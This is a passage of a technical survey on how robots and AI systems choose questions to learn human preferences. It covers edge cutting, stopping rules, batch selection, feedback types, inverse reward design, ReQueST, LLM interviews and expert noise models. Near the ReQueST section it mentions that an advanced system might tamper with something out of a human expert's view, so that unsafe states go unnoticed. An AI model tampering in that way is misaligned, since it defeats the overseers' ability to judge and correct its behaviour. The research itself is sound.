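Their example of why this is needed has, in effect, 1,024 possible decisions, numbered in binary, and ten questions that each ask for one digit of the right decision's number. The expert either answers all ten truthfully or reverses all ten answers, with equal probability, and an eleventh question reveals which. Together the eleven questions identify the right decision, but none of them provides any information about it by itself. A learner that greedily maximises information about the decision, or one that uses the one-step value of information, will instead ask "Is it number 1?", "Is it number 2?" and so on, for about 512 questions on average.

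Edge cutting avoids this problem. Any of the eleven questions eliminates half the hypotheses, one from each class, and so cuts three quarters of the edges. By contrast, asking about a single number would cut about 0.3% of them on average. After the first question, each of the other ten halves the remaining possibilities.

Real preferences are unlikely to form such a neat code, but questions can complement each other in milder ways. Learning how reliable a person's answers are doesn't reveal their goal, but it affects how much the robot can learn from everything else they say. Krause and Guestrin, in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014), give a more common reason why the value of information isn't submodular: it may take several observations to justify changing an action.

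Golovin and colleagues proved that the weight of cut edges is adaptive submodular. From this they derived a bound on the expected cost of the questions:

cost of edge cutting ≤ (2 ln(1/p) + 1) × cost of the best adaptive plan,

where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. This last step relied on a theorem from Golovin and Krause's *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010), and in 2017 Nan and Saligrama pointed out a flaw in the theorem's proof. Golovin and Krause replaced the bound with a weaker one, in which the logarithmic factor is squared. Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2019), in *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, then proved a logarithmic bound, and *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) reports a 2022 proof that has the original form multiplied by four.

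The bound is still logarithmic, but fairly weak. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, the original bound allows about 15 times as many questions as the best plan, and the factor of four raises that to nearly 60 times.

The original bound is even weaker when the expert can make mistakes, because edge cutting then treats every combination of an objective and a pattern of mistakes as a separate hypothesis. If the expert could get any of 100 two-answer questions wrong, each objective has 2^100 possible patterns of mistakes, and the factor in the bound is at least 139. The bound is then uninformative, since there are only 100 questions to ask.

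Golovin and colleagues also tested a faster approximation of edge cutting on a task much like reward learning. The task was to find which of four economic theories best described a person's choices between pairs of gambles. The people were simulated and answered according to the Bradley–Terry model. When the theories' parameters were known, the approximation identified the right theory more often than information gain did, and information gain beat random questions. Uncertainty sampling and the value of information did worse than random questions. When the parameters were also uncertain, information gain was slightly ahead. Greedy information gain can work well in practice despite lacking a guarantee.

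Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, extended edge cutting so that an unlikely answer reduces an edge's weight instead of cutting the edge. They found that simply multiplying the weight by the probability of the answer can favour a question with purely random answers over a useful one. Volume removal has the same flaw. They correct for it by subtracting the reduction that noise alone would cause. Their guarantee requires the expert's error rate on a question to be the same under every hypothesis. The Bradley–Terry model violates this condition because experts with stronger preferences make fewer mistakes.

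### Stopping when no question is worth its cost

In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018), ten people each answered 150 questions about driving and 150 about tossing a ball. The researchers judged that 70 questions had been enough for safe and sensible driving, and 100 for reasonable tossing. A good stopping rule would have spared the participants many of these questions.

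In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues proposed a rule that gives each question a cost, which can reflect how long it takes to answer or how hard it is to interpret. The robot asks the question with the highest information gain minus cost, and stops when that difference is negative for every question. The designer has to express the cost in bits, and so has to decide how many bits of information a minute of someone's time is worth.

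They claim that this rule is optimal. Their proof considers any further sequence of questions:

1. The total information is the sum of what each answer adds to the answers before it.
2. By diminishing returns, no answer adds more than the same question would provide if the robot asked it now.
3. No question is worth its cost now, so the whole sequence must lose.

The second step fails when the robot can adapt. Suppose a robot has to learn where a mug belongs among eight cupboards with two shelves each, and all 16 places are equally likely. The robot can ask which cupboard is right, or whether the mug goes on the top shelf of one particular cupboard. The expert always answers correctly.

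| | Which cupboard? | Top shelf of this cupboard? |
|---|---|---|
| Information now, in bits | 3.00 | 0.34 |
| Cost | 3.10 | 0.50 |
| Net value now | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Net value once the robot knows that this is the right cupboard | – | +0.50 |

Each question on its own now gives a net loss, so the robot stops under the rule. But if it asks which cupboard and then asks about that cupboard's top shelf, it gets 4 bits for a cost of 3.6, a net gain of 0.4.

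The proof would hold if the robot had to choose the shelf question in advance. A question about cupboard 1 has only a one-in-eight chance of concerning the right cupboard, so it would provide an average of 0.125 bits after the first answer, down from 0.34 before it. But a robot that chooses after hearing the first answer can always ask about the right cupboard and get a full bit.

The rule can also stop the robot too early when every question costs the same. Take the robot that is 95% sure its owner cares about the person, and suppose each question costs 0.08 bits. The coffee question provides 0.07 bits, so under the rule the robot stops. But it could ask that question once, and ask a similar one only if the answer is "B". The first question loses about 0.01 bits on average. The second gains 0.16 bits and is asked 15% of the time, which adds about 0.02 bits, so the plan comes out slightly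 ahead.

The rule's only possible error is stopping too early, because if a question is worth more than its cost, asking it and then stopping is better than stopping now.

Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, give the correct stopping condition for experiments in general. For any fixed way of choosing experiments, it is best to stop when stopping now is worth at least as much as the expected value of continuing, including the option to stop later. In the mug example, continuing is worth 0.4 and stopping adds nothing, so the robot should continue.

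The hard part of deciding when to stop is estimating the value of continuing. Cheng and Huan trained a system to do this and found that it could end up always stopping early. If it always stops after one experiment, it gets no data on the value of a second. They fixed this by forcing the system to continue at first and gradually letting it choose when to stop. The benefit was largest in problems where later experiments depended strongly on earlier ones.

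Bıyık and colleagues tested their stopping rule only in simulation. They used a cost that favours questions in which the two executions differ mainly in one feature, and tuned a constant in it on 100 simulated users so that the rule would stop once learning had levelled off. On 100 new simulated users, the rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. This is useful evidence that a rule tuned on some users also works for similar ones. However, the test could not reveal the error in the proof, because it compared stopping points along the same greedy sequence.

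### Stopping when little regret is left

A robot can also stop when its best execution is good enough. The expected regret of that execution is

expected regret = average over objectives of (best reward − reward of the chosen execution).

In the coffee example, the expected regret of path A is 0.50 before any questions, 0.23 after one answer of "A" and 0.09 after two. A robot with a tolerance of 0.1 would stop asking after the second answer and carry the coffee.

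Expected regret is also the most that further questions could gain, since even perfect knowledge of the objective could only remove it. If it is smaller than the lowest penalty for asking a question, in the same units, the robot should stop, however well it could plan its questions. This test avoids the mistake in the 2019 proof, but it is cautious, because a robot may have plenty of expected regret left and no questions that would reduce it enough to be worth asking.

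Chen and colleagues use a related rule, under which the robot stops asking when the probability of making the wrong decision falls below a tolerance. This rule counts all wrong decisions equally, whereas under a regret rule the robot can stop despite likely mistakes that would do little harm, and keeps asking about unlikely ones that would be serious. Both rules depend on the robot's belief being right, because a robot that is confident and wrong will calculate a low expected regret and stop.

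### Ten questions at once

Choosing questions one at a time also keeps the expert waiting while the software updates its belief and searches for the next question. In a batch method, the software chooses several questions together, and one or more people answer them before the next update.

Choosing the ten questions with the highest information gain usually gives near-copies of the best one, because small changes to an execution barely change the score. Asking the coffee question ten times would produce at most 1 bit in total, although the ten individual scores add up to 3 bits.

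Finding the most informative batch exactly is impractical. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, calculate that choosing 10 questions from a shortlist of 200 would mean evaluating about 2.25 × 10^16 combinations. One of several shortcuts they compare, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar questions on the shortlist and drops the less informative one until 10 are left.

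Their main method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. In its simplest form, a batch of two questions with information gains g₁ and g₂ and similarity s gets the score

g₁² × g₂² × (1 − s²).

The similarity is 1 for questions with identical differences in features and approaches 0 as those differences diverge. Two questions with gains of 0.30 bits each and a similarity of 0.95 have a score of 0.0008. Replacing one with a question that has a gain of only 0.20 bits, but a similarity of 0.2 to the other, raises the score to 0.0035. For larger batches, the score is the determinant of a matrix of these gains and similarities. The software builds the batch greedily, adding the question that raises the determinant most at each step.

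In simulations with 100 random reward functions and error-free users, this method learned best in four of five environments, and successive elimination did best in the fifth, a lunar lander. Taking the top ten questions performed worst overall of the six batch methods.

Choosing questions in batches of ten took about 3 seconds per question, while choosing them one at a time took an average of 36 seconds per question in the driving task and 146 seconds for a simulated swimmer. For 60 questions about the swimmer, that is about three minutes of computing instead of nearly two and a half hours. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference arose because the batch methods chose from a list generated in advance, while the one-at-a-time method constructed each question from scratch.

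Asking questions in batches yields less information per answer, because the later questions in a batch are chosen before the earlier ones are answered. Bıyık and Sadigh measured this in an artificial system designed so that every method could easily produce the feature differences it targeted. Choosing one question at a time gave the most learning per question, followed by the batch methods and then random questions. In the lunar lander and tossing tasks, however, the one-at-a-time method did poorly even per question, apparently because its optimiser got stuck on bad questions.

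Their worst-case guarantee for batches of b questions needs b times as many questions as choosing one at a time, because it assumes that only the best question in each batch is informative. Esfandiari and colleagues show that when the score is adaptive submodular, a flexible schedule can choose k questions from n in a number of rounds proportional to log n × log k and still get close to the guarantee of 63% of the best one-at-a-time plan's score. Fixed-size batches can do much worse, and the possible loss grows with batch size. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and making them larger over time, because the first answers change the belief most.

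## What can an expert be asked to judge?

A choice between two executions provides at most one bit, which limits how much a learner can gain by choosing its questions well. The expert could also rate an execution with a number, mark the moments where it goes wrong, say how much a feature matters, or do the task themselves. Some of these answers contain far more information than a comparison, but they take more time or skill.

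### What one answer can provide

An answer picked from K options provides at most log₂ K bits, which gives these limits:

| What the expert does | Most that one answer can provide | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two executions | 1 bit | Watching both |
| Picks the best of five executions | 2.3 bits | Watching five and remembering them |
| Sets the weight of one feature, on a nine-point scale | 3.2 bits | Understanding what the feature does |
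| Labels each step good, neutral or unsafe | 1.6 bits per step | Judging every step |
| Rates an execution with a number | Depends on how steady the ratings are | Using the same scale every time |
| Demonstrates the task | An action for every step | Being able to do the task |

Real answers give much less information than these limits allow. The coffee question yielded 0.30 bits out of a possible 1, and labels for neighbouring steps mostly repeat each other. Still, labelling steps (a form of critique) shows the robot where the problem is, which the bit count doesn't measure. If the owner just prefers path A to path B, the robot has to work out which part of B was the problem, whereas the label "unsafe" at the moment the cup passes over the laptop identifies it directly.

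For ratings, the limit comes from the expert's inconsistency. Suppose the robot's belief about an execution's reward is a bell curve with variance v, and the expert's ratings scatter around the true reward with variance s. One rating then provides

½ log₂(1 + v/s) bits.

That is half a bit if the variances are equal, and a full bit if v is three times s. So a rating gives more information than a perfect comparison only if the expert's typical error is less than about 58% of the robot's uncertainty.

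Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, collected ratings for every moment of an execution. Their simulated agent had to gather apples in a 3D arena. A paid contractor watched 50-frame clips and drew a curve with the mouse to show how the reward rose and fell. They report about 90 seconds per clip, though their totals (700 clips in 10 hours) give 51 seconds. Labelling is slow at either rate, since 50 frames last less than a second at normal speed.

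The curves were worth the effort, because an agent trained on them ate two of the three apples on average, while one trained on the labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral" ate barely one. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips in the first round showed the agent eating an apple, so there was seldom anything to label "good", whereas a curve also showed whether the agent was getting closer to an apple. But the researchers had told the contractor to base the curve on the distance to the nearest apple. People drawing curves of their own preferences would have no such formula, so their curves would probably be much less consistent.

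### A demonstration before the comparisons

In the 2020 work in which people trained a Fetch arm, Bıyık and colleagues also measured how many comparisons a demonstration can replace. The robot uses the demonstration to form its starting belief:

P(weights | demonstration) ∝ exp(0.02 × R(demonstration)) × P(weights).

It then updates this belief with comparisons as usual. The rationality coefficient is 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons, so the robot treats a demonstration as only a rough guide.

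(The formula leaves out a term. The probability of a demonstration should be divided by a total over every path the person could have taken, and that total differs from one set of weights to another. Without it, the belief shifts towards any feature that the demonstration has a lot of, even if every other path has just as much.)

With simulated users, adding one demonstration to 10 comparisons taught the robot as much as adding 20 comparisons in the driving task, 25 in the lunar lander and 10 with a simulated Fetch arm. Three demonstrations worked better than one in the lunar lander, but with the Fetch arm they worked worse than one, though still better than none. Good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, and several poor ones led the robot to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

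Bıyık and colleagues found that a simulated teacher did about as well with five demonstrations as with one demonstration plus 15 comparisons, so four extra demonstrations were worth roughly 15 comparisons. They therefore compared the same two options in their study with people. For real people the comparisons were worth more, probably because many struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. The robots trained only on demonstrations also tended to give too much weight to avoiding the obstacle. In a test where the obstacle stood closer to the arm, some didn't reach for the goal.

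Starting with the demonstration is a sensible default. It provides the same information at any point, but a robot that has already seen it can avoid asking about things it shows. For a single question, this proves that demonstrating first is at least as good as demonstrating later, because the robot picks the best question given the demonstration. Bıyık and colleagues extend the proof to a series of questions, but they assume that greedily picking the best next question each time leads to the best series, which isn't guaranteed.

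### Three flights for Alice

An expert can also judge candidate reward functions by looking at the behaviour each one produces. The idea comes from inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. There, the system treats a designer's reward function as evidence that the resulting behaviour was good in the environment where the designer tested it, rather than taking the function literally.

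Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, turn this into a series of questions. Each question offers a small set of reward functions, and the expert picks the one whose behaviour they like best. The answer model is

P(expert picks function f) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour that f produces),

where β is the rationality coefficient. With two functions and β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model applied to the two resulting behaviours.

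Their example is a shopping assistant that buys flights for Alice. She wants to pay as little as possible, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. The choices they describe fit these three flights:

| Price | Layover | Overnight | True reward for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | yes | yes | −6 − 5 − 3 = −14 |
| $7 | no | yes | −7 − 3 = −10 |
| $8 | yes | no | −8 − 5 = −13 |

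Alice starts with a reward function that penalises only the price, and the assistant picks the $6 flight. She sees the layover and adds a penalty of 5 for it. Now the assistant picks the $7 flight, which is the best one, so she thinks she has finished. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight travel, and on her next trip the assistant buys a cheap overnight flight that she doesn't want.

The assistant couldn't have discovered this from her finished function. The $7 flight is the best of the three as long as Alice's dislike of flying overnight is worth less than $6. To learn more, the assistant has to ask about flights that she wouldn't choose. It can offer two functions that ignore layovers, such as one that counts only the price and one that counts only overnight travel. The first picks the $6 flight and the second picks the $8 flight. Alice likes neither flight, but she slightly prefers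 the $8 one, so she picks the second function.

Both flights have a layover, so the layover can't explain Alice's choice. She must be willing to pay at least $2 more to fly by day. With the earlier result, this puts her dislike of overnight travel between $2 and $6, and the true figure is $3. The conclusion is less firm if she sometimes chooses badly. Her rewards for the two flights differ by only one point, so under the Bradley–Terry model she would pick the $8 flight 73% of the time.

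The example shows why Mindermann and colleagues use small sets. When a designer can choose from every possible function, the choice reveals only which behaviour is best, so with three flights there are three possible answers. Comparisons between pairs can reveal the full ranking of the flights, which has six possible orders.

Mindermann and colleagues give several reasons to generate the question from reward functions, even though Alice could have compared the two flights directly. There are usually far fewer sensible reward functions than possible executions, so good questions are easier to find. Each execution generated this way is also the best one for some goal, which makes it easier to understand than a random one. An expert can also judge many functions at once by moving a slider for one feature's weight, while the other weights stay fixed, and watching how the behaviour changes.

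### One training environment, a hundred tests

The researchers tested the method with simulated experts in two settings. In one, the assistant picked from 100 flights with 20 random features each. In the other, an agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects, approaching "hot" objects and avoiding "cold" ones. The simulated expert answered 20 questions about a single training environment. After each answer, they measured the system's regret in 100 new environments with the same true reward function but different flights or objects.

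The first comparison used randomly drawn sets to isolate the effect of small set size. After as few as five questions, these sets gave lower regret than repeatedly letting the simulated designer choose from all 10,000 functions. Large sets did better on the first question because a wide choice quickly reveals the best behaviour in the training environment. After that, only comparisons between worse behaviours could add much information.

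Choosing the sets by information gain gave substantially better results than choosing them at random. The benefit grew over successive questions, because a random set is unlikely to target the little remaining uncertainty. Building a set of five greedily, one function at a time, worked as well as searching through 10,000 random sets. The slider questions worked well even with a single free feature, and worked best when the system chose both that feature and the fixed values of the other features.

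The method could also learn a reward function more complicated than any used in its questions. In one test, the true function had hundreds of terms for interactions between features, while every question used simple weighted sums. This worked because the system learns from the behaviour rather than from the weights offered. When the system wrongly assumed that the true function was also a weighted sum, it became confident but had high regret in the new environments.

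The simulated experts answered according to the system's own answer model, and they chose as reliably from large sets as from small ones, which people may not do. The method also can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, addresses this by asking about batches of environments that the agent encounters in use, and reports that this approach adapts quickly to new features. However, the expert has to answer each question separately for every environment in the batch. Until the agent has learned enough, it plans cautiously, for example by assuming the lowest reward given by any of several plausible reward functions.

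### Where the executions come from

The system needs some behaviour to show the expert. Sadigh's driving system constructs its executions by optimisation, and other methods pick from a large random pool. A third option is to show what the agent currently does. This takes no extra work and reveals mistakes the agent is about to make, but it reveals nothing about places the agent doesn't go.

Stored recordings are safe to use and may already exist, but the expert can judge only the behaviour they contain. Rahtz and colleagues therefore expect learning from recordings to need more data. They add that without a simulator, the only way to check the finished agent would be to run it in the real world.

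Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, have the system imagine executions instead. Their method, ReQueST, has five steps:

1. Let the agent act at random, and train a model of the world that predicts what each action leads to.
2. Use this model to construct imagined executions that should be worth asking about.
3. Ask the expert to label every step good, neutral or unsafe.
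4. Train several neural networks to predict the labels, and turn their average prediction into a reward.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the expert is satisfied, then let the agent plan with the learned reward.

In step 2, the system constructs four kinds of execution. The first has the steps on which the networks disagree most. The second has the highest predicted reward, so that the expert can catch bad behaviour to which the networks assign a high reward. The third has the lowest predicted reward, which provides examples of unsafe behaviour that would otherwise be rare. The fourth differs as much as possible from everything the expert has labelled, which helps early on, when the networks' disagreement is a poor guide.

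Reddy and colleagues describe the disagreement score as uncertainty sampling, but it is better than that. They measure how far each network's prediction lies from the average prediction, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and take the mean. Written out, this equals

H(average prediction) − average H(each network's prediction),

which is the information gain about which network is right. A step that every network considers a toss-up scores zero, just as the apple question did.

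The optimiser could easily construct executions that make no sense to a person. To prevent this, the system adds a bonus, weighted by a constant λ, for executions that are likely under the world model. In a car-racing game, the best results came from requiring every step to follow the world model. In a navigation task, the system needed to be free to ask about any position.

### Learning about a trap without falling into it

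In the navigation task, an agent must reach a goal in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. During training it starts in the lower left and rarely goes near the trap. In the test it starts in the upper right, with the trap between it and the goal. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that asked only about real executions, one taking random actions and the other following the current reward model. Neither learned to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents fell into the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never fell into the trap.

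The first demonstrations went up and to the right to reach the goal, so the networks predicted even higher reward for going further in that direction. The executions with high predicted reward therefore headed for the far corner. The simulated expert labelled them neutral, which corrected the error.

This test was close to a best case for ReQueST, because the researchers designed it so that only a method that could ask about distant places would succeed, and they wrote the world model by hand. Car racing is better evidence, because training and test conditions were the same. ReQueST beat both other methods there, as well as random executions generated by the same world model. Leaving out the low-reward executions did the most harm, because without them the car seldom left the road. But when Reddy and colleagues tested the navigation agent from its usual starting point, ReQueST did no better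 than asking about real executions, and sometimes did worse. Imagined executions are most useful when the agent will face situations that it seldom meets in training.

The claim that the agent never has to visit unsafe states holds for its questions to the expert, but the random actions in step 1 may lead to accidents. The same world model can then be used for many tasks, so the agent need not take that risk again for each one.

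Rahtz and colleagues replaced the random actions and the simulated expert with people. Twenty contractors, who were told to avoid the apple arena's dangers, spent 160 hours exploring it, and the reward curves took 10 more hours. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent fell at least 900 times before it learned not to, though it then ate all three apples. ReQueST cut the number of falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on the size of the arena. All the remaining falls happened while the contractors were exploring, and removing those recordings did not significantly change the finished agent's safety.

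Most of the human effort went into modelling the world and only 6% into judging behaviour, so the approach takes a lot of human effort for a single task. The study doesn't show how much the choice of clips contributed. The first 500 were random and the next 200 had the highest or lowest predicted reward, but no comparison agent learned from random clips alone. Performance levelled off after about 250 clips, so many of the clips may have been unnecessary.

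Two of the limits they discuss would affect real robots. If a robot holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor, the cup can go from safe to broken with almost no warning, so the expert has no near-misses to label. The expert must also recognise an unsafe state on sight, which may not be possible if an advanced system has tampered with something out of view.

### Questions in words

An expert can express preferences in words without watching any executions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to interview people about three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. The interviews used open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions, or examples that GPT-4 generated for the person to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph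 about their preferences or, for the articles only, labelled examples from an existing collection.

In the study, 388 participants spent five minutes on the task and then judged new cases. GPT-4 predicted those judgements from what each person had provided. By the researchers' count, interviews led to better predictions than written paragraphs in six of ten settings, and in seven after accounting for speed. Yes-or-no questions beat paragraphs on all three subjects, though the difference for the bread question could have been due to chance. For articles, interviews also beat labelling stored examples. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

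The researchers simply told GPT-4 to ask informative questions, without any belief or acquisition function. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, added both. Their main test is the game of twenty questions, in which the system has to work out which person, animal or thing the other player has in mind. On each turn it does the following:

1. Ask the language model for a varied list of candidates that fit the answers so far.
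2. Have the model check each candidate against every earlier answer, drop those that don't fit, and give the rest equal probability.
3. Ask the model to propose several questions.
4. For each question and each candidate, read off the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no".
5. Calculate the information gain from these probabilities, and ask the best question.

Step 5 uses the same subtraction as before. In their illustration, the system is trying to identify a famous man born in the 20th century. The answer to "Is he European?" has an uncertainty of 0.97 bits, but only 0.17 bits if the system knows who the man is, so the question is worth 0.80 bits. The answer to "Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal?" is almost as uncertain, at 0.89 bits. But, as with the apple question, knowing that the man is Barack Obama, for example, hardly helps to predict the answer. The remaining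 uncertainty is 0.88 bits, so the question is worth only 0.01 bits.

The table shows how often the system found the answer with GPT-4o, out of 100 games in each category.

| How the system chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model simply asked | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| The model picked from the proposed questions | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 88 | 64 | 49 |
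| Information gain | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| Information gain, without checking candidates against earlier answers | 25 | 52 | 19 |

Across all the models and categories tested, information gain raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over letting the model ask. The last row shows how much this improvement depends on the belief. Language models often suggest candidates that contradict earlier answers, and a good acquisition function can't make up for that.

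Choudhury and colleagues also had the system recommend films after asking five multiple-choice questions about a person's taste. A second language model played 200 people. Choosing questions by information gain improved the recommendations, while uncertainty sampling did no better than letting the model choose the questions itself. Questions about taste often have no clear answer even for someone whose taste is known, so the subtraction in information gain matters more here than for facts about animals.

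Later systems vary what the information is about and the order of the questions. *CLAIM* (2026) has several language models answer the user's request before and after a simulated reply to each clarifying question. It then picks the question that most reduces the variety of their answers, so it ignores differences in intent that wouldn't change the response. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to ask general questions, such as one about a favourite genre, before specific ones about particular artists. It creates the training data by removing facts from a user's profile one at a time, most specific first, and having a model write the question that would recover each fact. The model being trained then learns to ask these questions in reverse order.

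### When acting is also a question

*When to Ask a Question* (2026) models the basic trade-off in such conversations. The language model has information about what is available and can ask the user what they want, but every question annoys the user. An assistant can also act on its best guess of what the user meant and wait for a correction.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant accounts for possible corrections when it decides whether to act or ask first. It adds the expected benefit of a correction to the expected reward of its first attempt, subtracts the burden on the user, and compares the total with the value of asking first. When simulated users could correct its answers, it asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections also fell. That combined number rose for every other method compared in the test. Relying on corrections makes sense for factual questions,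 where a wrong answer wastes a few seconds, but not for a robot whose first attempt might spill coffee on a laptop.

Stronger reasoning doesn't seem to produce this judgement by itself. With more time to reason, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification and apparently used the extra effort to polish its answer to whatever it had assumed the user meant.

Nearly all of these results come from users simulated by language models. Human annotators agreed with the decision of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' simulated user to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate people well on articles and email addresses but not on the ethics of stealing bread. Simulated users may therefore be least reliable on questions about values.

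### What people say and what they accept

One participant in Li and colleagues' study wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". The participant had not thought of every case when writing the rule, and a single example showed this. For email addresses, the participants' written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. Asking about made-up examples was the only kind of question that clearly improved the predictions. An execution can likewise show what an expert's description of a robot's task left out. The owner of a kitchen may say "keep the coffee away from the laptop" and only discover on seeing a path that 30 centimetres is too close, or that the robot moves alarmingly fast. Words can also be misunderstood. Li and colleagues point out that someone who enjoys articles about tennis may want to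 follow the professionals or to improve their own serve.

A question in words can cover many cases at once, which is hard to do with executions. Establishing that the owner never wants hot drinks carried over electronics would take many paths, and the laptop in this kitchen would still be the only example. An open-ended question also lets the owner mention something that nobody thought to include. The coffee robot's four features don't include motor noise, so it can't learn from choices between two paths that the owner hates the noise. Open-ended questions did particularly well for articles, where tastes are broad and hard to list in advance.

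## What happens when experts err or disagree?

In the examples so far, the robot has known exactly how noisy its owner's answers are. In practice, someone has to guess the noise level, and that guess determines how much each answer changes the robot's belief.

### Setting the noise level

The rationality coefficient β, which multiplies the rewards in the Bradley–Terry model, sets how noisy the expert's choices are. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and mistakes become rarer as β increases. Suppose one hypothesis gives execution A one point more than execution B, and another gives it one point less. Each time the expert chooses A over B, the odds on the first hypothesis rise by a factor of e^β.

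| | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the expert picks the better execution | 62% | 88% |
| Odds after one answer of "A" | 1.65 | 7.4 |
| Odds after five answers of "A" | 12 | 22,000 |

Suppose the owner's true coefficient is 0.5 but the designer has set it to 2. After five answers of "A", the robot puts its chance of being wrong at about 1 in 22,000, but the correct figure is about 1 in 13. Five answers of "B" would bring the odds back to even, but a robot this confident will usually have stopped asking. The opposite mistake does less harm because it wastes the owner's time without misleading the robot. If the true coefficient is 2 and the robot assumes 0.5, it needs eight agreeing answers to reach the confidence that two would justify.

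These odds also assume that mistakes are independent. If an owner misjudges the same distance in the same way every time, five answers provide little more information than one, but the formula still treats them as five independent answers.

The robot can instead keep a belief over both β and the objective. If it starts with equal probability on β = 0.5 and β = 2, five answers of "A" bring the odds to 81. Four answers of "A" and one of "B" bring them to only 10, because the "B" is also evidence that the owner is noisy. With β fixed at 2, the same mixed answers would give odds of about 400.

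This works only if something fixes the scale of the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Doubling every reward changes the answers in exactly the same way as doubling β. A designer can fix the scale by, for example, requiring the squared weights to sum to one.

In their study of easy questions, Bıyık and colleagues derive two ways to choose questions when β or another part of the answer model is unknown. The first counts only information about the weights, averaged over the possible answer models. The second is much faster to compute, but it counts information about the weights and the answer model together, so it may use questions to learn how noisy the expert is.

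### Letting the expert say "about equal"

If an expert can't tell two executions apart, a forced choice produces a random answer that the robot then treats as evidence. Bıyık and colleagues therefore also tested a third answer, "about equal". Their model adds a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that the expert can notice:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(A) − R(B)))

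P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

If δ is zero, the expert never answers "about equal" and the model is the ordinary one. With δ = 1, the value in most of their simulations, an expert comparing two equally good executions gives that answer 46% of the time. On the coffee question, an owner who cares about the laptop would wrongly choose path A 12% of the time instead of 27%, and the question's expected information would rise from 0.30 to 0.35 bits.

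In simulation, the third option, "about equal", consistently reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning. Part of the benefit came from the information in the "about equal" answers. Choosing A shows only that A is probably better, while "about equal" shows that neither option is much better than the other. When the researchers discarded these answers, learning slowed in the driving, tossing and Fetch tasks, though hardly at all in the abstract system. The option still helped when the system had to learn each user's threshold for answering "about equal".

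Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two reasons for being undecided. An indifferent person sees little at stake, as with the apple. A conflicted person sees strong reasons on both sides, as the owner might if every path endangered either the laptop or the person. In their simulations, a system learns how someone would choose among five recipients, each described by five features. It assumes that all answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, but undecided people who have to choose anyway follow some other rule. The table shows how much value the learned rule loses as a result, as a share of the range between the best and worst choices.

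| What undecided people do when forced to choose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Go by the most important feature that separates the two | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the recipient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned rules made good choices in most cases and very bad ones in a few. When simulated people could report that they were undecided, the system learned much faster, and at most levels of indecision it beat a system whose forced choices followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. At one moderate level, its average loss after 25 questions was 0.03%, compared with 1.2% for those ideal forced choices and 1.8% for a system that discarded undecided answers. Asking whether people were indifferent or conflicted made almost no difference, so a single "undecided" button seems to be enough. However, the simulated people reported their indecision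 accurately, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse the button to avoid the effort of deciding.

### How people depart from the model

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The 404 people they analysed each completed three to five sessions of 60 choices, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time. The rate may be higher among the general public, since about 1,400 people started the study and the analysis left out those who failed an attention check or stopped before the third session.

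The Bradley–Terry model can account for some of this inconsistency. It predicts the most mistakes on pairs that are close to a tie, and people changed their answers most on pairs that their other choices suggested were close. The model can't account for changes in how much weight a person gives each feature. When the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. The least consistent people kept changing their weights, and models trained on an individual's choices mispredicted this group's choices 16 percentage points more often than the most consistent group's.

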